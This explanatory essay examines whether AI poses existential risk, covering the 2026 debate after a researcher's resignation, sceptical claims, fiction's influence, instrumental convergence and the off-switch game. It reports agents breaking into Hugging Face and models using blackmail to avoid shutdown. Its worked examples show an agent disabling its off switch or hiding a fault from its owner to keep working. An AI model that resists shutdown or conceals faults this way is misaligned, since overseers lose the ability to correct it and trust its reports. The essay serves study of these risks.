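# Science fiction or real risk: could machines threaten humanity, and would they have to be autonomous?

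## What do the two sides disagree about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top US laboratories, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics answer that the idea of such a danger comes from films, and that AI systems are tools, so any harm comes from the people who use them.

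The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, working on the first stage of training language models. In posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The next day he publicly agreed with Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.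 Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than most headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

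Sceptics responded quickly, but their objections differed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and complained that end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real risks harder to deal with. But in a comment quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he mainly disputed Coxon's timing and found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two laboratories plausible. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as a bid for investment, on the logic that a product that could end the world must be very important. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise called the destruction of humanity a story that the industry has imposed.

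The charge of salesmanship doesn't fit Coxon well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months without any shares, which vest only after six. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that such warnings invite hearings and pauses, which could hurt the stock-market listings both companies are aiming for. Neither point is much evidence about what executives gain from talk of world-ending power. But a speaker's motive affects only how far to take his word for a claim, since a sales pitch can also be true.

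Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that percentages like Hubinger's 10 per cent are "absolutely unscientific". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, more or less agrees. He says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that anybody who gives a figure is making a wild guess. So Hubinger's figure reflects how worried one well-placed researcher is, and neither it nor a figure of zero is based on a calculation.

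### From a language model to an agent

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models or agents built from them. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. To produce a reply, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one of the likely fragments and adds it to the text. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer writes by hand. In the first stage of training, a computer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of each fragment that actually came next. Later stages reward some kinds of output, such as a computer program that passes its tests.

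A model that only answers questions affects the world only when somebody reads the answer and acts on it. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* contrasts such a model with an agent that can browse the internet, run code and pursue a task under limited supervision. An AI agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, carries it out through software, reads the result and chooses again.

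Suppose a user types a request to book a dental check-up for next week, at a time when she is free. A control program sends the model this request and a list of available actions: read the calendar, edit the calendar, open a web page, fill in a form, send an email. The model outputs a line of text naming one action, reading next week's calendar. The control program reads the calendar and adds to the text that the user is free on Tuesday morning and on Thursday after three. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs an instruction to open the dentist's booking page. The only slot offered there is on Wednesday at ten, when the calendar shows a staff meeting.

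The next pass might produce a question to the user. It might equally produce an instruction to move the staff meeting, since editing the calendar is on the list and the request doesn't rule it out. In that case, the user would have chosen the goal, but nobody would have chosen to move the meeting. One pass then fills in the form, another reads the confirmation page, and the last writes a short message to the user, which ends the loop.

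### Degrees of autonomy

The booking agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. This depends on who sets the goal, who approves the steps and who can stop the system. If the control program shows the user each action and waits for a click, the agent has very little autonomy, however capable its model is, and it has more if it can act without the click. A dental practice might give an agent even more autonomy by setting a broad goal, such as keeping the appointment book full, and letting it run for months while the owner looks at a monthly total. That agent would set most of its own intermediate goals.

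A person can have the power to stop a system without having other kinds of control over it. An owner who has approved none of an agent's actions can still switch it off on his own laptop, if he notices in time that he should. He cannot easily stop it if it also runs on someone else's machines.

A tool is a system that acts only when a person directs it and whose output a person decides how to use. The same model can be a tool or the core of an agent, depending on the control program and the permissions that people grant. Whether "AI" is a tool therefore has to be answered separately for each arrangement.

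Many sceptics who deny that AI is autonomous mean that it lacks genuine autonomy, the ability to set its own goals and not just its own steps. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and cannot decide anything. The booking agent has no genuine autonomy, but it still moved the meeting. The distinction also matters in more serious cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July 2026, they were pursuing a testing goal, according to Big Technology. They had not invented a purpose of their own, but the break-in happened outside human supervision. People may agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether those agents were autonomous.

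### Kinds of harm

Axios describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Accidents should be included as a third.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI, as when a thief orders an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts. An accident is unintended harm that people can still notice and repair, like the displaced staff meeting. Loss of control begins when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that if people stood in the way of such a system's goals, it could one day spread new pathogens, or hack into early-warning systems to convince people to start a nuclear war. But he rates misuse as the higher risk over the next year or two. The categories can also overlap, since a person could maliciously release a system that nobody can then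 stop.

Public estimates of the danger from AI mix extinction, the death of every human being, with catastrophes that may kill a great many people but leave survivors. Axios notes that the slang term for these estimates, "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, covers literal extinction for some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society for others. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's is for extinction within three decades, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could leave many survivors. People often make the mistake of comparing these figures as if they were estimates of the same outcome.

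### Five sceptical claims

With these distinctions in hand, the sceptical view comes apart into five claims:

- (a) The danger comes from fiction.
- (b) A machine without genuine autonomy cannot threaten humanity.
- (c) Present systems are tools under human control, and harm comes from the people who use them.
- (d) Present systems could not wipe out humanity.
- (e) The matter can therefore wait.

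The five claims need separate tests, because evidence against one may not refute the others, and few sceptics hold all five. Big Technology calls the extinction forecasts science fiction "as of now", which is close to (a), but also says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Snoswell and colleagues collect answers from five experts, three of whom deny that AI poses an existential risk. One of the three holds that AI is only as good as the people using it, which is (c). Another stresses how little language models understand, which supports (d), and warns that talk of superintelligence distracts from biased decisions and lost jobs.

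One of the two experts who answered yes worries more that people will use AI to destroy civilisation, through militarisation and surveillance, than that AI will take over by itself. The expert accepts the second half of (c) but treats it as a reason for alarm, and the harm would be no smaller if people were to blame for it.

Coxon and his critics do not really disagree about claim (d). *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes Coxon telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." In his view, the worst that current models can do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He nevertheless floated a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In a follow-up post, which appears in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger rated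 the risk from present models as low and said that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Russell also told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems, and urged governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine.

All three accept (d) and reject (e). This is consistent, because (d) describes today's systems, while (e) is advice about when to act and doesn't follow from (d) alone. A town may need to start building a levee while its river is low, if the levee takes longer to build than the river takes to rise. To get from (d) to (e), a sceptic also has to claim either that later systems will not be dangerous or that the danger will grow slowly enough for people to respond.

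The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a reason for the former. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world can come only from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. Pinker's argument counts against the possibility of a machine that knows everything, but a machine could fall well short of that and still be dangerous, so the argument is not enough to establish (e).

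### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong found that the two sides disagree less about present facts than about forecasts and mechanisms, roughly as one would expect if much of the dispute is about future systems (*Why They Disagree*, 2026, revised September 2026). They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme with many guests from AI research and industry, from its first episode in April 2018 to March 2026.

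Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them. They labelled each premise as a fact (something is or was so), a forecast (something will be so), a causal belief (one thing brings about another), a value judgement or a definition. They also supplied any unstated premises that an argument needed. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked independently at every stage, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and made the final decision.

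The procedure yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concern existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and tested whether one person could consistently hold both. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82.0 per cent), one person could not. For these pairs, the models looked for the premises that conflict and separated root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement, from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. The table compares the make-up of the root disagreements with that of the arguments themselves. The two would match if people disagreed about things in proportion to how much they talked about them.

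| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Guests talk about facts more than anything else, but they clash over facts about half as often as you would expect from how much they discuss them. They clash over forecasts more often than expected.

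For example, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement to three sources. First, LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, starting with a machine as smart as a cat and with new guardrails at each stage, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Second, LeCun believes good AI systems could be used against rogue ones, while Yampolskiy believes an existential failure allows no second chance. Third, they disagree about whether the long record of countermeasures against new technologies applies to such a failure. The models labelled the third disagreement as factual, though it can hardly be settled by looking up a fact.

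The study also groups the arguments on each side by the mechanism they rely on, and several groups match the five claims fairly well. Eight optimistic arguments, from eight speakers, are that AI is a tool without a will, so the danger lies in human misuse. Six are that machines lack the evolved drives that would give them a motive to do harm, which is a version of (b). Ten are that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is the usual support for (e). Claim (a) applies to only a minority of the pessimistic arguments. Four follow the pattern of *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, in which the creation turns hostile and attacks its makers, while fourteen rely on a very capable system whose goals happen to have no place for people.

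One host picks the guests, and his programme leans towards science and technology, so these shares describe the people who appear on it, not experts in general or the public. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues account for this in their margins of error, which put the excess of causal disagreement between 6.4 and 16.9 percentage points.

The dependence on language models is more troubling. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but that check did not cover the later comparison of pairs, which produced the 40.1 per cent figure. In that comparison, both working models found the same conflict in 74.2 per cent of cases and agreed on its exact location in 59.9 per cent. Speakers also leave value judgements unspoken more often than any other kind of premise (42.5 per cent of the time), so a text-based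 method could undercount moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued with one another for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models. That supports the broad pattern reasonably well, but the exact percentages less so. The recordings also stop in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether the events of that summer changed what the two sides accept as fact.

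## Does calling the danger science fiction count against it?

Claim (a), that the danger comes from fiction, was still common in September 2026. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the arguments that AI could cause human extinction "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. He thinks they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help laboratories recruit.

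Someone who calls the danger science fiction may mean that the idea is false, that a good story has carried people away, or that nobody can test it. Novelists and engineers have both written about the idea for a long time, so it helps to look first at where it came from.

### The idea in fiction

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler argued in an article, "Darwin among the Machines", that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He worked the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The machines in the novel never attack anyone, and the Erewhonians ban them only because of what they predict machines will become if they develop further.

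The story of a robot revolt came with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Its artificial servants kill most of humanity and in doing so lose the secret of making more robots. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew after concluding that their willingness to switch it off endangers the mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid killing machines after the survivors.

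In some stories, the machines don't hate people. The robots of "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, so they stop people from doing anything that might injure them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers seize control of the world to prevent war, the job their makers gave them.

### The idea in technical writing

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so they would soon outstrip people. At some stage, he thought, we should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon". In another warning from the same year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead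 With AI?*, Turing said that even if we could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled". But he said little about how a machine would come to do something its makers didn't want.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, gave a more detailed answer in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in. His counterexample was a draughts program. A simple version gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning version stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have best matched the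 won games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer.

His other point was about speed. To stop a machine in time, a person must have a switch and know when to use it. Wiener compared someone without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

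Wiener applied the same reasoning to war. A learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. He wrote that people should therefore be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we ...".

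Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, pointed out in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, which could then do the same. He expected an "explosion" that would lead either to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He still wanted the machine built, and his later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

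The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had not explored the most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

So claim (a) is partly right as history. Turing cited a novel, and Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Wiener defended Butler and illustrated his point with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story about wishes that come true too literally. But none of them offered a story as evidence. Wiener based his case on what learning programs had already done and on how slowly people react.

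### The film plot and the argument

The table sets the usual film plot beside the technical argument.

| Feature | Typical film plot | Technical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | The machine hates or fears people | The machine pursues a badly chosen goal, and people are in the way |
| Consciousness | The machine wakes up, then turns on its makers | Skill and speed are enough |
| Robot bodies | Humanoid robots do the killing | Software acts through factories, weapons or laboratories |
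| Sudden revolt | War breaks out within moments | Harm may build up unnoticed for months, or follow a rapid growth in capability |
| Human victory | The survivors win | Nothing guarantees that people can recover |

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known illustration of harm without malice when he said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. Stone (2025) reports in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who takes the danger seriously, thinks a system needs no self-awareness to pose an existential threat. Bengio has also complained that films like *The Terminator* give a false picture of how people build AI.

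The films are closest to the argument in how suddenly disaster strikes, since Good's intelligence explosion could be quick. They differ most in the ending. A film needs survivors who can fight back, and they usually win, however implausible that is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this preference for scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias".

HAL fits the right-hand column surprisingly well. It kills because being shut down would prevent its mission, so its survival is an instrumental goal, one it pursues for the sake of another. A sceptic who points out that Hollywood's robot armies are absurd therefore refutes the scenario in *The Terminator*, but not those of HAL or Wiener's bottle factory.

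### Is an idea from fiction false?

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), when physicists knew that atoms held a great deal of energy but did not know how to release it quickly. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of power from the atom as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read the novel a year earlier, saw a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction. In a chain reaction, an atom absorbs one neutron and releases more than one, and these trigger the same reaction in other atoms. Szilard patented the idea and kept the patent secret, because he knew from Wells what it could lead to. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

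Rutherford could accurately have called the atomic bomb science fiction in 1933, and it was still built. But Wells's novel wasn't evidence for the bomb, and plenty of similar fiction has turned out wrong. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone network becomes a mind and takes over in 1975. In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas wipes out Europe's entire population. The war that came nine years later killed about seven per cent of it, according to Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026).

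In 1950 Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would kill all life on Earth. Landau-Taylor objects that weather spreads fallout far too unevenly to cover the globe. Physics confirmed Szilard's first idea but counts against the popular fear that grew out of his second, and knowing which of the two ideas had appeared in a novel would not have helped anyone predict this.

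### Do vivid stories distort judgement?

The charge has more force against people who reason from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has probably done more than anyone to spread the fear of extinction from AI, gives one of the best statements of it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that when he raises the subject of advanced AI, people bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the world from events that somebody invented and selected for a plot. A novelist describes one future in full detail without saying how likely it is, and readers may then remember it almost as if it had happened. People make this mistake when they expect a robot revolt because they have seen one on screen, or when they conclude that advanced AI must be safe because they find killer robots ridiculous.

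Landau-Taylor describes how the distortion spreads. Intellectuals work out, usually correctly, that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then write vivid scenarios in which this happens within a decade or two, based on looser assumptions that they state carefully. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the assumptions. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest. He finds this pattern in fears of global irradiation, overpopulation and resource depletion, among others, and thinks fear of AI is the latest case.

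Critics can drop caveats too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. Landau-Taylor also quotes a clarification from the *AI 2027* team that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and that 2027 was only the single most likely year, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032.

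The long list of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios with dates attached, but a poor guide to whether the next prediction will come true. If one of them had come true, there might be nobody left to add it to the list. Other disasters may not have happened because people acted to prevent them. Landau-Taylor himself credits filters and treatment plants, which most wealthy countries made compulsory, with cleaning rivers and ending acid rain. He also accepts that technology's destructive power grows over time, and he tells readers to judge each forecast on its technical merits.

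The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suspects a different distortion. He told Stone that people who imagine AI turning on humanity are giving it the values of startup founders, who pursue growth regardless of the consequences. That could help explain why the idea caught on in Silicon Valley, but not why Turing and Wiener held it in the 1950s.

### Can anyone test the claims?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, demands that claims about existential risk be falsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they are not, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. They have a stake in the matter, since they published the essay on the website of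 Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil make a similar complaint about academic work, having reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

The objection is correct about the broadest claim, that AI will some day kill everyone, because no number of years without a catastrophe could refute it. Pessimists also seldom predict anything distinctive about the years before the catastrophe. If they and the optimists expect to see the same things until the last moment, nothing that happens before then can support one side over the other.

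The claim that AI will never kill everyone is no easier to test than the claim that it will. Only human extinction could refute it, and nobody would be left to record that. So untestability can't be a reason to believe the reassuring claim, and people have to make decisions about AI either way. This is a better reply to the essay than one reader's objection that it is unreasonable to insist in advance that only empirical evidence can count. That objection is weak if it means that a chain of plausible steps can justify near-certainty.

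Safety engineers, whose methods Khlaaf has applied to AI, regularly assess disasters they cannot stage. To assess the risk of a reactor meltdown, they test the pumps and valves and calculate what would happen if several failed together. People can also test parts of the argument about AI, such as whether systems resist being switched off or take steps that nobody approved. Forecasts with dates are testable too. Good predicted that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

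Such tests can be hard to interpret, partly because of fiction. Stone describes experiments in which models used blackmail and corporate espionage to avoid a shutdown. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that the training data contain many stories about rogue AI, so the models may be role-playing characters from them. If she is right, the experiments are weaker evidence that a drive for self-preservation arises naturally. But an agent with access to real equipment could do the same damage by imitating HAL as by acting on its own drive, and Mitchell herself asks what difference the distinction would make to us.

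Khlaaf's demand is therefore reasonable for each step of the argument, and it gives strong reason to doubt anyone who claims near-certainty about the whole argument. But it doesn't show that the probability is low.

### Company interest and the Distraction Argument

Critics also object that the story serves AI companies, whether or not it is true. An opinion article in Scientific American accuses corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

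Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) hype and investment increase; (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame the discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future systems.
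2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect of the talk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in other fields, yet the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play risks down. Google publicly called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. Neither fits a strategy of exaggerating catastrophic risk. They also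 cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject premise 2, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, judging by internet searches and the funding of ethics organisations.

Gebru could fairly answer several of these points. Executives may have been powerful already, but warnings of a danger that only their engineers understand give them a new reason to be consulted. Newsom said that the bill he vetoed could burden California's AI companies, so his veto is at least as clear an example of an industry escaping regulation as of a politician's concern for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment, but Landau-Taylor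 says that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create their AI laboratories, which would mean that warnings about the AI race helped to start it.

The reconstruction also leaves out a possible direct harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doom encourages nations to race for AI, including military AI, and the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about global tensions. That would be harmful even if the talk distracted nobody.

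People on both sides have interests that invite suspicion, though. Uuk, the second author of the reconstruction, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. On the other side, Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, urged people to concentrate on current problems. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, one of whom is a Google vice president, warns that focusing on extinction may keep society from dealing with present dangers. Fear of future systems may attract investment, as Seymour argued, but a company can also gain from dismissing that fear if it might otherwise lead to a law against building them.

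Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would not prove claim (a), because it is about how people should spend their time and money, and a real danger can also be a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms could prioritize cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which might do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

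## Does a machine need a will of its own to be dangerous?

Claim (b), that a machine without genuine autonomy cannot threaten humanity, usually rests on an argument about evolution. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set it out in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. People link the two because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom cleverness brought rank and offspring. The will to survive is a separate instinct that evolved through natural selection in even the simplest animals. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that these systems lack the instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

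LeCun and Zador think that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they cite other species as support. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. LeCun and Zador expect that even superintelligent robots fighting a third world war would remain under human command.

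Pinker draws the same distinction in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts most of this but reaches a far more worrying conclusion. He too warns against assuming that intelligent machines would have human passions. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, one pursued for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The two sides disagree about what a machine would do to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

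### Goals that serve other goals

The standard reply to the argument from evolution is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it picks its actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will rank shutdown very low. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been shut down. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicts that a sufficiently powerful chess robot of this kind would resist being unplugged unless its designers were very careful. He predicts that it would also copy itself to other machines and take resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

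Bostrom states the idea in general form as the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. They include staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because not doing so would cause trouble that interferes with much else they want. He also notes that a program that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

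For example, suppose an agent completes one task a day for 100 days, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will shut it down after day 10. The agent can leave the off switch alone, or it can give up 5 tasks' worth of work to disable it. It chooses whichever option results in more completed tasks on average.

- Leaving the switch alone: 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 tasks
- Disabling it: 100 − 5 = 95 tasks

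The agent disables the switch, even though its calculation puts no value on its survival and nobody has given it any fear or ambition. If *p* is the probability of shutdown, leaving the switch alone yields an expected 100 − 90*p* tasks. That is fewer than the 95 expected from disabling it whenever *p* exceeds 1/18, or about 0.056.

In the same calculation, if the job ended on day 10, a shutdown that day would not interrupt any work, so the agent would have no reason to touch the switch. LeCun made a similar point in a 2019 online debate with Russell, arguing that a robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

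One such safeguard is a penalty for disabling the switch. Disabling it is worth 13 more tasks than leaving it alone, so any penalty above 13 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 20, disabling yields 75, so the agent leaves the switch alone. LeCun is therefore right that designers can remove the incentive without removing the goal.

But the designers have to get the size of the penalty right. If the same agent has 1,000 days of work, leaving the switch alone yields 802 tasks and disabling it yields 995, so the penalty must exceed 193. The penalty of 20 that worked for the 100-day job is far too small. The penalty also covers only the actions its designers thought of. In the 100-day job, an agent that avoids shutdown by hiding a fault from its owner never touches the switch, and it gains 18 tasks if hiding the fault doesn't reduce the work it can do.

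Pinker thinks a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not make mistakes of this sort, because understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He considers the scenarios self-refuting, since they require a machine that can work out how to rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. That is a good answer to stories about literal-minded genies, but the 100-day agent may understand that its owner would object. By Pinker's own distinction, knowing what people want is different from wanting it, so this understanding affects the agent's choice only if its objective or training gives the owner's wishes some weight.

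### The off-switch game

A penalty is added to an agent that would otherwise interfere with its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) looked for an agent with its own reason to leave the switch alone.

In the game, a robot can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would be good for her.

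Suppose the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the action would benefit her by 60 units and a 0.3 probability that it would harm her by 40. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average. Waiting is better than acting at once by 12 units, the expected harm that she prevents.

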